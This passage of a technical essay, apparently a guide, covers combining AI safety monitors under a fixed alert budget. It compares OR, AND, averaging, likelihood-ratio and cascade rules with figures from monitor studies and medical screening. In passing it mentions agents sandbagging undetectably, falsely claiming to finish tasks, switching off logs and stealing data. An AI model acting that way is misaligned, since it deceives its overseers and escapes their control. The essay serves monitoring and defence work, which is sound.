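At matched thresholds, which hold the ensemble to A's original 200 alerts, it catches 63 bad sessions. All four results fit in a small table:

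| Bad sessions caught | 200 alerts | 345 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | 70 |
| A or B | 63 | 75 |

B adds three catches in the left column and five in the right. The frozen comparison moves from the top left to the bottom right, so it changes the monitors and the budget at once. The company could also split the gain of 15 by adding B first, for three catches, and then raising the budget, for twelve. Either split is valid, so anyone reporting one needs to state the number of alerts at which they measured complementary coverage.

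The ensemble gains less at 200 alerts than at 345 because B fills fewer places. At 345 alerts, B's 145 exclusive alerts replace the sessions that A ranks from 201 to 345, and they contain five more bad sessions than the ones they replace. At 200 alerts, the ensemble keeps A's top 115 sessions and replaces those ranked from 116 to 200 with 85 from B, which contain three more bad sessions. At both budgets, B adds about 3.5 bad sessions per hundred alerts replaced.

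Real monitors may not follow this pattern. A monitor's top alerts are usually its most precise, so under a tight budget, adding a second monitor means replacing some of the first monitor's better alerts. But the replacements are also the second monitor's better alerts, and the company can't tell in advance which effect will be larger.

If reviewers can open only 200 sessions, the relevant gain from adding B is three catches. The gain of five is relevant to a company willing to pay for the review of 345 alerts a day, which could choose between the ensemble, with 75 catches, and A alone, with 70. Investigating A's 345 alerts would take 4,870 minutes and require between thirteen and fourteen reviewers, compared with slightly more than fourteen for the ensemble. The company would get ten of the fifteen extra catches by hiring more reviewers, without installing B.

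### Stacked monitors in a matched test

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) makes this comparison with seven monitors that check users' requests to a chat model. Four read the text: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Two are activation probes. The seventh, Latent Guard, measures whether the chat model's activations are closer to their average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real users, then counted how many it missed of 344 harmful requests that the chat model did not reliably refuse. A miss could therefore lead to a harmful answer.

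The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. Karne then tried all 21 pairs under the OR rule. With frozen thresholds, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard together missed 108, but their combined false positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

| Harmful requests missed, of 344 | 1% false positive rate | 1.8% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 153 | 116 |
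| gpt-oss-safeguard or WildGuard | 163 | 108 |

In the frozen comparison, the pair catches 45 more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Of these, 37 are budget inflation, because gpt-oss-safeguard catches them by itself at the higher false positive rate, and eight are complementary coverage. When both are set to a 1% false positive rate, the pair misses 163 requests, ten more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The 95% interval for the pair's misses is 145 to 180, so the true difference could be zero or slightly in the pair's favour. None of the other 20 pairs did better under the OR rule at 1%.

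Overlapping misses explain only part of the result. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would. But if gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard had missed requests independently at their matched thresholds, they would still have missed 149, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Most of the damage came from tightening the thresholds to keep both monitors within the alert budget. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, roughly what the budget allows each member of a pair, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 238 requests and WildGuard missed 221.

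The more monitors an ensemble has, the stricter each one's threshold must be to stay within the alert budget. All seven monitors together, with a shared false positive rate of 1%, missed 184 requests. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 323 of the 344 requests and Qwen3Guard missed all of them, so a monitor with a seventh of the 1% budget adds few catches.

Karne's matching rule also somewhat disadvantaged the pairs, because both monitors had to be equally strict even if one was much better than the other. An uneven split could have given gpt-oss-safeguard nearly the whole 1% budget. The results therefore show that equal shares didn't help, but not whether a small share for a second monitor would.

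For 13 of the 21 pairs, averaging the two monitors' scores did better than flagging whatever either one flags. But only one pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone at a matched 1%. That pair, again gpt-oss-safeguard with WildGuard, missed 133 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. Because it is the best of 21 pairs, its lead would probably be smaller on new requests.

Comparing each pair with the best of all seven monitors suits a company that can run any of them, but a company that can't run gpt-oss-safeguard should compare each pair with the better monitor in that pair. By that standard, one pair did gain under the OR rule. The more elaborate of the two probes and Latent Guard together missed 250 requests, compared with 259 for the probe alone. The best single monitor can also change with the budget. WildGuard missed more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard at 1%, but at 5% it missed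 80, while gpt-oss-safeguard missed 108 at a slightly lower rate of 4%. An ensemble that raises more alerts should therefore be compared with the single monitor that performs best at that higher number of alerts.

### Two models or two runs of one

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used something close to the third control. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were inserted into each. Song tested whether a second review finds more of the 150 errors when a different model, GPT-5.4, does it than when Claude reviews the work again in a new session. The reviewers were looking for mistakes in finished work rather than misbehaviour by an agent, but the comparison has the same structure.

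| Reviews | Errors found, of 150 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 | 37.3% |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42.7% |
| Two by Claude | 64 | 42.7% |
| One by each | 85 | 56.7% |

The mixed pair found 21 more errors than two Claude reviews, a gap too large to put down to chance. But the gap may come from including a stronger reviewer rather than from using different models, since GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. Two GPT-5.4 reviews are therefore the fairer control. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, they found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82. That lead of 4.1 percentage points could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3.

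The 85 errors are also fewer than independent reviewers would have found. Claude found 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. If their misses were unrelated, the share they found together would be

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 ≈ 0.64

or about 96 errors. They found 11 fewer because they tended to catch the same ones. The result is still compatible with a useful second reviewer, just as B is useful at 200 alerts even though independence would predict 80 catches at frozen thresholds instead of 75. A comparison with independence measures how much two monitors' catches overlap. It doesn't measure whether the extra catches justify the extra alerts.

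Song matched the number of reviews but not the number of false alarms. Averaged over all runs, 31.5% of Claude's findings and 27.5% of GPT-5.4's matched an inserted error, while GPT-5.4 found more of the errors. Together these averages imply roughly four findings per review for Claude and seven for GPT-5.4. The mixed pair therefore probably raised more false alarms than two Claude reviews did, and some of its 21 extra catches may be budget inflation. (Some of the unmatched findings may also be real flaws that nobody inserted, since Song counted only the 150.)

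Two other features of the test may have widened the gap. The work was in Korean, and Song's program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords. In the run behind the figures above, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Claude's results also varied between runs, with 56 errors found in the first, 37 in the second and 29 in the third. Across combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The headline figures are the highest in both ranges.

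Song repeated the comparison on published results from another benchmark, where older models had judged whether 900 answers contained mistakes. The mixed pair caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the bad answers than two reviews by one model, a difference that could be chance. Mixing models raised the catch rate on answers from GPT-4 and lowered it on answers from Llama 2, and in every comparison the false positive rate moved in the same direction as the catch rate. Changing the second reviewer mostly changed how readily the pair flagged answers, as expected from budget inflation.

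### What a second medical test adds

Doctors have combined tests for decades, often under the OR rule, and medical statisticians have worked out what the rule can and can't do. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the second test as an "add-on" to an established one and stresses that the result depends on how the two tests are related among people with the disease and among people without it. For monitors A and B, the relation among bad sessions is

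OR catch rate = A's catch rate + (1 − A's catch rate) × B's catch rate on what A misses

which gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.75. B catches 50% of all bad sessions but only 37.5% of those that A misses. A test report that gives only the 50% leaves out the number that decides how much B adds.

The same relation bounds the false positive rate. The OR rule's rate is at most the sum of the two tests' rates, as Broemeling (2011) notes in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, and at least the larger of the two. For A and B, with rates of 1.41% and 1.52%, the OR rule's rate must be between 1.52% and 2.93%. The actual rate is 2.73%, near the top of the range, because the monitors share only 20 false alarms.

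Combining tests can add many false alerts, as it did in a study of lung nodules. Li, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative evaluation of solitary pulmonary nodules and adenocarcinoma invasiveness*, examined 183 patients who were about to have a small growth removed. A detailed CT scan alone caught 87.2% of the cancers and left 78.9% of the harmless cases unflagged (its specificity). When they also counted a patient as positive if a urine or blood test was positive, the catch rate rose to 98.8%, but specificity fell to 9.5%, so the combination flagged about 90% of the harmless cases.

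The limits also reveal a problem in these figures. Only 19 of the patients had harmless growths. The urine test wrongly flagged seven of them and the scan four, so the two together could have flagged at most 11, or 58%. Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of 86% for that pair, which is impossible if all the rates describe the same 19 people. The 9.5% can't be a share of 19 people either, though it matches 2 out of 21. The OR rule can't raise specificity, but the reported size of the fall is unreliable. Readers can run the same check on a comparison of monitors in a minute.

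Li and colleagues also combined the three tests and some facts about the patients in a regression model, which caught 92.7% of cancers with a specificity of 84.2%. Both figures are better than the scan's, which suggests that the OR rule, rather than the added tests, caused most of the false alarms. But the improvement in specificity is only one patient, and they chose the model's threshold using the same patients they tested it on.

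*Use of multiple inflammatory marker tests in primary care* reports a similar pattern with larger numbers. C-reactive protein (CRP), one of several blood tests family doctors use to check for inflammation, gave a false positive in 19.3% of the people tested. Flagging patients if either CRP or plasma viscosity was raised increased that share to 32.5%. Combining CRP with a third test raised the AUROC for relevant disease only from 0.682 to 0.688. A second test of this kind barely improves the ranking of patients, so most of the extra cases it finds under the OR rule probably come from flagging more people.

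Sometimes the extra alerts bring no extra catches. In cervical screening, a lab can test a sample for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, or examine the cells under a microscope (cytology). In *Protecting the underscreened women in developed countries*, the HPV test caught 94.4% of women with precancerous changes or worse, both alone and combined with cytology. Cytology added only false alarms, which lowered precision from 16.8% to 15.0%.

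A second test can also add neither catches nor false alarms. Broemeling reports a study that used CT and MRI scans to look for narrowed sections of the heart's arteries. Of 58 narrowed sections, both scans found 36, CT alone found 10, MRI alone found none and both missed 12. MRI also appears to have raised no false alarms that CT didn't. If so, the OR rule gives the same answers as CT and the AND rule gives the same answers as MRI, so neither rule improves on the scan it matches.

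*Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests* (Macaskill, Walter and colleagues, 2002) uses likelihood ratios to decide between a single test and a combined one. The positive likelihood ratio is the catch rate divided by the false positive rate, and higher is better. The negative likelihood ratio is the share of bad cases missed divided by the share of harmless cases left unflagged, and lower is better. A test is superior if it has the better value for both ratios.

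| | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A at 200 alerts | 42.4 | 0.41 |
| A or B at 345 alerts | 27.5 | 0.26 |
| A at 345 alerts | 25.2 | 0.31 |

The ensemble at 345 alerts has a worse positive ratio than A at 200 and a better negative one, so neither is superior. In such cases, Macaskill and colleagues ask whether the expected extra true positives, here 15, are worth the expected extra false positives, here 130. If two tests return only yes or no, that judgement is the best one can do. Most monitors produce a score, so the company can also compare the ensemble with A at 345 alerts. The ensemble is better on both ratios there, so the company doesn't need to make that judgement.

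### Failures that only one monitor catches

A total count treats every bad session as equally important. Suppose the ensemble had caught 60 bad sessions at 200 alerts, the same number as A alone. The totals would show no benefit from adding B, even though the two sets of 60 would differ. If the ensemble had caught three attempts to switch off the company's logs that A missed, and missed three cases of an agent skipping a test that A caught, the company would probably want to keep B.

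Cervical screening faces the same problem. ecancer's *HPV testing is better than the Pap test at detecting cervical cancer* reports research finding that adding cytology to the HPV test is unlikely to detect cancers that the HPV test would miss. However, Polychronopoulou and Ren (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of the Aptima hrHPV Nucleic Acid Amplification and Papanicolaou Co-Testing*, point out that cytology can detect cancers not caused by HPV, which an HPV test cannot look for. Both can be right, because cancers without HPV are rare enough to make little difference to the total, but a woman who has one depends on cytology to detect it.

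The gap is visible when researchers count by type of cancer. *Previous cervical cytology and high-risk human papillomavirus testing* examined the earlier test results of patients with invasive cervical cancer in Shandong, China. The HPV test had caught 134 of 139 squamous cancers, the most common type, but only 14 of 18 adenocarcinomas, which start in gland cells. Among patients who had both HPV testing and cytology, at least one test caught 13 of 14 adenocarcinomas. These numbers are far too small to show how much cytology helped, and the two groups of patients differed. But the HPV test may do worse on adenocarcinomas, which can't be seen from its overall catch rate of 94.4%.

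AI monitors can have gaps of the same kind. In METR's tests, for example, some sandbagging left no sign outside the agent's written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only actions could not detect it at any threshold. The company can look for such gaps by checking where A ranks each of B's 15 exclusive catches. If A ranks a session 230th, A would have caught it alone with a slightly larger budget. If A ranks it 6,000th, A has a blind spot that lowering its threshold can't realistically cover.

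This argument is easy to abuse, because if the company divides bad sessions into enough categories, almost any monitor will be the only one to catch something in one of them. The company should therefore list the severe kinds of failure before it sees the results, and decide how many ordinary catches it would give up for each. It also needs enough test cases of each kind, because with only two cases, a monitor could easily be the only one to catch one of them by luck. For failures that rarely occur in real traffic, the company will need to use prompted or injected cases.

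A monitor that covers one severe kind of failure doesn't need half the budget. Suppose a rule flags any session in which an agent tries to switch off logging, and raises three alerts a day. To make room, the company would drop the three lowest-ranked of A's 200 alerts. Even at A's average precision of 30%, those three would catch fewer than one bad session a day on average, and the lowest-ranked alerts are usually less precise than that.

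## Combining the outputs of unlike detectors

The OR rule needs only a verdict from each monitor, so it can combine monitors of any kind. Other ways of combining monitors need a score from each one for how suspicious a session is, and unlike monitors score on different scales. A probe returns a logit, a number with no upper or lower limit. A judge may return a whole number from 1 to 10, and a rule returns yes or no. If the company averaged a logit of 3.0, a judge's score of 8 and a 1 for the rule's yes, the judge would have the most influence simply because its numbers are larger. Two judges with the same prompt may not share a scale either, because some models give high scores more readily than others.

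### Putting scores on one scale

Suppose those three outputs all describe the same session. The company can convert them to a common scale with its test set of 500 bad and 2,000 harmless sessions, and it has several conversions to choose from:

| | Probe | Judge | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 3.0 | 8 | yes |
| Harmless sessions with an output at least as high | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Standard score | 2.5 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
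| Likelihood ratio | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Logarithm of the likelihood ratio | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Probability that the session is bad, at a base rate of 1% | 13% | 5.7% | 9.2% |

The second row ranks the session against harmless traffic. Of the 2,000 harmless sessions, 40 have a logit of 3.0 or more, 100 get at least an 8 from the judge, and 20 set off the rule. Each count divided by 2,000 is a p-value, which is also the false positive rate the monitor would have if its threshold were just low enough to flag this session. The conversion needs no bad sessions, and if the company ranks against all of a day's traffic instead, it needs no labels. But the ranking gives the same value to any two sessions that score above all 2,000 harmless ones.

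A standard score is the number of standard deviations by which an output exceeds the average for harmless sessions. If the probe's logits on harmless sessions average −2.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, a logit of 3.0 has a standard score of 2.5. Standard scores are comparable only if the distributions have similar shapes. The judge's 8 has a higher standard score (3.0) than the probe's logit of 3.0 does, even though more harmless sessions get an 8 from the judge than a 3.0 from the probe. The rule's standard score of 9.9 is even more misleading. It is high only because the rule rarely fires on harmless sessions, which makes its standard deviation tiny, and it would dominate an average of the three scores.

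A likelihood ratio can also describe a single output, as the share of bad sessions with that output divided by the share of harmless ones. The judge scored 90 of the 500 bad sessions (18%) and 60 of the 2,000 harmless ones (3%) at exactly 8, so the ratio for that score is 6. Few sessions have a probe logit of exactly 3.0, so the company has to count those in a narrow band around it. Unlike the first two conversions, converting to likelihood ratios requires labelled bad sessions, but it also takes into account how often bad sessions produce the output. The rule's yes is the rarest of the three outputs among harmless sessions, but the probe's 3.0 is stronger evidence that a session is bad.

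The last row converts the ratio into a probability:

probability = ratio × base rate ÷ (ratio × base rate + 1 − base rate)

The base rate has to come from live traffic. In the test set, 90 of the 150 sessions that scored 8 are bad, so a probability calibrated on the test set would be 60% instead of 5.7%. The likelihood ratio is the same in the test set and in live traffic. As Broemeling notes, the probability always rises with the ratio, so ranking sessions by either gives the same order.

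Calibrating a single monitor in this way doesn't usually change which sessions it ranks highest. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested temperature scaling, a common method that divides a model's logits by a constant, and reports that it made the probabilities of every content moderator in the test more accurate without changing a single verdict. Calibration matters more in an ensemble, because rescaling one member's logits changes how much that member counts in an average.

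### Rules that need few labels

Once the outputs share a scale, the company can combine them in several ways:

| Method | What it ranks sessions by | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OR with shared quantiles | the more suspicious of the ranks | none |
| AND with shared quantiles | the less suspicious of the ranks | none |
| Mean | the average converted score | harmless sessions, for the conversion |
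| Logistic regression | a weighted sum of scores | bad and harmless sessions |
| Likelihood-ratio ordering | the ratio for each combination of outputs | many bad and harmless sessions |

"Shared quantiles" means that every monitor flags the same share of traffic. In the matched comparison, A and B each flagged their top 115 sessions, for a total of 200 different sessions. The company would have got the same 200 by giving each session the better of its two ranks and opening every session ranked 115th or better. *Uncertainty-Driven Anomaly Detection for Psychotic Relapse Using Smartwatches* (2026) applies the same idea to heart rate and sleep scores, where taking the maximum works like an OR rule and taking the minimum works like an AND rule.

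The rules differ most on sessions to which only one monitor gives a high suspicion score. For example, one session's score might be in the top 0.1% of harmless traffic on one monitor and the top 30% on the other, while a second session's scores are in the top 2% on both.

| Rule | 0.1% and 30% | 2% and 2% | Opened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR (smaller share) | 0.1% | 2% | first session |
| Product of the shares | 0.03% | 0.04% | first session |
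| Mean of standard scores, if bell-shaped | 1.8 | 2.1 | second session |
| Mean of the shares | 15% | 2% | second session |
| AND (larger share) | 30% | 2% | second session |

In *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) work out which kind of evidence suits each rule when the tests are independent. Multiplying the shares works best when real cases tend to produce a few extremely small ones. Adding standard scores works best when the underlying measurements follow a bell curve and all shift by the same amount. They find using the smallest share, and therefore the OR rule, "very difficult to justify in practice". It is optimal only if one test reacts and the others look as they would for a harmless case, except that none is more extreme than the one that reacted.

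That assumption is close to what a company should expect when its monitors cover different failures, though it would be strange for several experiments on the same question, the case Heard and Rubin-Delanchy have in mind. A detector for stolen data may give a very high score to a session that gets an ordinary score from a detector for faked test results. The OR rule suits such monitors, and a mean would dilute the one useful signal.

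The OR rule works poorly when a weak monitor gets as many alerts as a strong one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways of finding runs where an agent wrongly claims to have finished its task. When each could flag 10% of runs, a small detector trained on word counts caught 72% of the false claims and the best language-model judge caught 13%. At 5%, the detector caught 51% and the judge caught 6%. If the two split a 10% budget equally and never flagged the same run, they could catch at most 51% + 6% = 57%, well below the 72% the detector caught when it used the whole budget. Each method catches some false claims that the other misses, so giving the judge a few alerts might still help. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion* also warns that both the OR and AND rules work poorly when the members differ greatly in skill, and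 recommends choosing their thresholds jointly.

The AND rule is most useful for removing one monitor's false alarms. In prostate cancer screening, *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer* considers adding a second blood marker because the standard test raises too many false alarms. To use its whole budget, the company has to loosen both monitors' thresholds until both flag the same 200 sessions. The AND rule works best when the monitors catch the same bad sessions but raise different false alarms, which is the opposite of what suits the OR rule. It fails on bad sessions that any one monitor can't detect, because a session's lowest suspicion score limits its rank.

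*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows this on a toy task with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A monitor that read the model's internal features had a false positive rate of 1% to 4%, and raising an alert only when a hand-written rule also fired removed all the false alarms. But when Munigety assumed that the rule would fail on 5% of real queries, the AND combination could catch at most 94% of errors, compared with 99% for the feature monitor alone. The paper also concludes that AND becomes the better choice as misses are weighted more heavily relative to false alarms. This contradicts its cost formula, in which a heavier weight on misses favours whichever monitor catches the most errors.

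### Averages and learned weights

Averaging works best when the monitors are about equally good and look for the same thing, because their random errors partly cancel. Suppose two monitors each separate bad sessions from harmless ones by d standard deviations, and their errors have a correlation of r. If the scores are bell-shaped, their average separates the two groups by

d × √(2 ÷ (1 + r))

Averaging two monitors that are each as good as A and have a correlation of 0.5 would catch about 74% of bad sessions at A's false positive rate, compared with 60% for A alone. With a correlation of 1, averaging would gain nothing. If the second monitor were useless and its errors were unrelated to A's, averaging would cut the catch rate to about 32%. A useless monitor also wastes alerts in an OR ensemble at matched thresholds, but in an average it can change the rank of every session.

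Gains from averaging are often small. In Karne's matched test of request monitors, only one pair of 21 beat the best single monitor. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) averaged the calibrated probabilities of 66 pairs of text classifiers. Two of its pairs beat their better member by 0.0035 and 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% intervals for both gains include zero.

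Anthropic had better results when it combined a probe with a separate classifier to detect attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the two logits:

combined logit = w × probe logit + (1 − w) × classifier logit

They tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards, with every monitor and pair set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe and the classifier together missed substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing the classifier with a smaller one helped only modestly. The classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Because the flag rates were equal, the gain can't come from a larger alert budget. They chose the weight w on the same exchanges they used for the test, which favours the pair, but equal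 weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference.

If the monitors differ in quality, the company can learn the weights from labelled sessions. Logistic regression models the odds that a session is bad:

log odds = a + b₁ × score 1 + b₂ × score 2 + …

A rule's output enters as 0 or 1. A monitor that adds no information to the others gets a weight near zero, so including a weak one does little harm. The constant a depends on the proportion of bad sessions in the training data, but it shifts every session's score equally and so doesn't affect their order. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, prove that ranking cases by their probability of disease given all the test results gives the highest possible catch rate at every false positive rate. They recommend estimating that probability by regression, "at least in large samples".

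The regression can still fail if the sample is small or the formula is wrong. A plain weighted sum, for instance, can't give a judge's high score more weight when the probe's score is also high. Regression also fits all the sessions, while the company cares mostly about the few near its threshold. In *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, Meisner, Carone and colleagues instead choose the weights that catch the most cases at a fixed false positive rate. This optimizes the right quantity, but when the false positive rate is low, the weights depend on a small number of harmless cases. Like thresholds, the weights must be learned and tested on separate sessions.

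### Ordering verdicts by likelihood ratio

If every monitor returns only yes or no, the company can work out the best possible combination by counting. The method relies on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933. For any limit on the false positive rate, no rule catches more bad cases than one that flags cases in descending order of likelihood ratio until it reaches the limit, and picks at random among cases tied at the cut-off. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (2007), apply it to combinations of verdicts. Two monitors can produce four:

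| Monitors that flag the session | Share of bad sessions | Share of harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35 ÷ 100 | 20 ÷ 9,900 | 173 | 55 |
| A only | 25 ÷ 100 | 120 ÷ 9,900 | 20.6 | 145 |
| B only | 15 ÷ 100 | 130 ÷ 9,900 | 11.4 | 145 |
| Neither | 25 ÷ 100 | 9,630 ÷ 9,900 | 0.26 | 9,655 |

Reviewers should therefore open the 55 sessions that both monitors flag, then the 145 that only A flags. These 200 sessions are exactly A's own alerts, and 60 of them are bad. At these thresholds, B's verdicts add nothing to a budget of 200, and by the lemma no other use of the same verdicts could do better. B's verdicts would help with other budgets. If reviewers could open only 100 sessions and knew only the verdicts, they would open the 55 and a random 45 of the 145, and catch about 43 bad sessions, compared with about 30 in a random 100 of A's alerts.

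The matched OR ensemble nevertheless caught 63 bad sessions with 200 alerts. This is consistent with the lemma because the ensemble used more information. A yes from A could mean that A ranked the session 5th or 195th, whereas graded scores let the company replace the bottom of A's list with sessions near the top of B's. The company can add this information to the counting method by splitting each monitor's output into several levels, such as "top 115", "116 to 200" and "not flagged".

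Multiplying the monitors' separate ratios, instead of using the joint counts, is correct only if the monitors are independent among bad sessions and also among harmless ones. A and B share far more false alarms than independent monitors would. A flag from A has a ratio of 42.4 and a flag from B has a ratio of 33, which multiply to about 1,400, but the true ratio when both flag a session is 173, roughly an eighth of that. The ratios for the probe, judge and rule at the start of this section multiply to 900, which implies a 90% chance that the session is bad, but the real chance could be far lower if all three tend to react to the same harmless behaviour.

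Barreno and colleagues prove that the OR and AND rules are among the optimal rules if the monitors are independent, but they may not be otherwise. In one example, the likelihood ratio is 3.75 when only the first monitor flags a case, but 3.25 when both do. The second monitor is slightly better than chance by itself, yet the best rule treats its flags as weak evidence that a case is harmless. No OR rule, AND rule or vote with positive weights can do this.

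The number of combinations doubles with each monitor added. Barreno and colleagues could handle 20 monitors in a minute but estimated that 40 would take almost a year and a half. A company would run out of labelled sessions with far fewer monitors. Seven monitors produce 128 combinations, many of which would appear in the test set once or not at all. Barreno and colleagues treat a combination that appears only among bad cases as having a nearly infinite ratio, which did better in their experiments than smoothing the counts. This treatment is risky under a small alert budget. If a combination appears in one bad session in the company's test set and in no harmless ones, that one session represents 0.2 bad sessions a day. Its absence from 2,000 harmless sessions is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 2,000, or 15 harmless sessions a day. The combination could therefore have a precision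 of just over 1%.

A statistical model can reduce the number of quantities to estimate. *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) combines one detector's continuous score with several yes-or-no detectors to recognise text written by language models. It assumes that the verdicts are independent once the model accounts for how hard each text is to classify, an idea from the statistics of exams. On 32,000 texts of the kinds used in training, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.600 for the score alone to 0.664. On new kinds of text, the learned likelihood ratios no longer held, and the combination reached 0.889, compared with 0.922 for the score alone. A version that adjusted itself to the new texts reached 0.911. A company that expects its traffic to change may do better with equal weights, which are rarely optimal but don't depend on past labels.

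### Dividing alerts between kinds of failure

All these methods assume that every bad session matters equally. If it doesn't, the company can give each kind of failure a severity weight and divide the alerts accordingly. Suppose it adds a detector, D, that looks only for attempts to steal data, and decides that catching one attempt is worth four ordinary catches. It starts with all 200 alerts on A and moves them to D in blocks of 20, always giving up A's lowest-ranked alerts:

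| Alerts moved to D | Ordinary catches lost | Thefts caught | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 2 | 4 | +14 |
| Second 20 | 2 | 2 | +6 |
| Third 20 | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Fourth 20 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The company should stop after the third block, with 140 alerts for A and 60 for D. In general, a split is best when the last alert of each detector has the same expected value:

severity × chance that the last alert is bad

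If the last alerts from two detectors differ in value, the company can gain by moving an alert from the detector with the lower value to the other. If reviewer minutes are the limit, it should first divide each value by the minutes the alert takes to review. The comparison depends on the precision of each detector's last alerts, not of its whole list. In this example, the total stays at 60 catches, but the weighted value rises by 21.

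The company could get the same result from one queue that ranks every session by its expected value, if it has calibrated probabilities for each kind of failure. Meta does something similar with posts that may break its rules. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes review queues that rank posts by predicted severity, expected views and review time. Meta combines hand-written and learned risk models into a single ranking score that gives more weight to the reliable ones, according to *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022). An algorithm keeps adjusting the calibration because rule-breaking trends change.

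A reserved quota can fix two weaknesses of a single queue. First, the company may not know how likely a session flagged for a rare failure is to be bad. If it has never seen data theft in its own traffic, its estimate may be close to zero, and none of D's alerts would enter the queue. Reviewers would then never look at the sessions that could correct the estimate. Second, if a new customer's harmless work raises A's scores, A's alerts could fill the queue and crowd out D's.

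Setting aside ten alerts a day for D would prevent both. About one in ten alerts at the bottom of A's list is bad, so the quota would miss about one ordinary catch a day. D would make up for that loss if it caught one theft every four days. If D has fewer than ten sessions worth reading, the company can return the unused places to A. A quota is harder to defend once the company has reliable estimates, because it can then at best match the equal-value split.

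The same reasoning applies to groups of users or tasks. A limit on the overall false alarm rate doesn't limit the rate in any one group, so Gao suggests either capping the rate in the worst group or giving each group its own budget. But each group then needs enough cases to set and check a threshold, and several groups in Gao's experiment had too few.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap detector reads everything and decides which cases a more expensive one reads. Its catch rate is

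first stage's catch rate × second stage's catch rate on the cases it receives

Suppose monitor A passes its top 1,000 sessions to a judge, and these include 82 of the 100 bad sessions. Even a perfect judge could catch at most 82% of the bad sessions, because it never sees the other 18. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* makes the same point about medical tests: a poor first test harms the whole sequence, however good the second test is. The first stage should therefore have a loose threshold. The company can set it by how many sessions it can afford to have the judge read, since reviewers will see only the 200 that the judge ranks highest.

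If the second stage reviews only what the first flags and both must agree, a cascade is an AND rule with a lower bill. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, show that the order of two tests doesn't affect who ends up positive, only the expected cost:

cost = first test + chance that the first test is positive × second test

The cheaper test should usually go first, but a more expensive one can go first if it sends far fewer cases to the second test. Böttcher and Felder assume the tests are independent when they calculate accuracy, but the cost formula holds without that assumption.

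Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems. In the first, a classifier that used a third of the main classifier's compute screened every exchange and passed on about 10%. The system used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that total. In the second, a probe replaced the small classifier and passed on 5.5% of live traffic. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the total fell to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. The second system's final decision weighted the probe's logit at 55% and the classifier's at 45%, so the second stage added to the first stage's evidence instead of replacing it.

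Hired attackers also found serious weaknesses less often in the second system, but this is weaker evidence that combining the probe and classifier helps than the matched test on stored exchanges. They found one weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the first system. If the second system were as easy to break as the first, they would still have found one or none almost half the time. The second system also flagged more live traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%, so the two weren't on the same alert budget.

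Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and flags it if it scores above the upper one. A language model reads only the prompts in between. Medical papers call a similar rule "believe the extreme". Unlike the AND rule, the two-threshold rule prevents the second stage from overruling the first stage's most confident flags, but the lower threshold still caps the catch rate because the system misses any harmful prompt that scores below it.

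When Gemini 2.5 Flash read 8% of the prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either Flash or the probe alone. One cascade also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, presumably because Flash's answers then replaced correct ones from the probe. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error instead of fixing the number of alerts. Because attacks are rare, they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks. A company with a fixed alert budget therefore can't tell from their result how many more attacks the cascade would catch.

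### When a detector gives no answer

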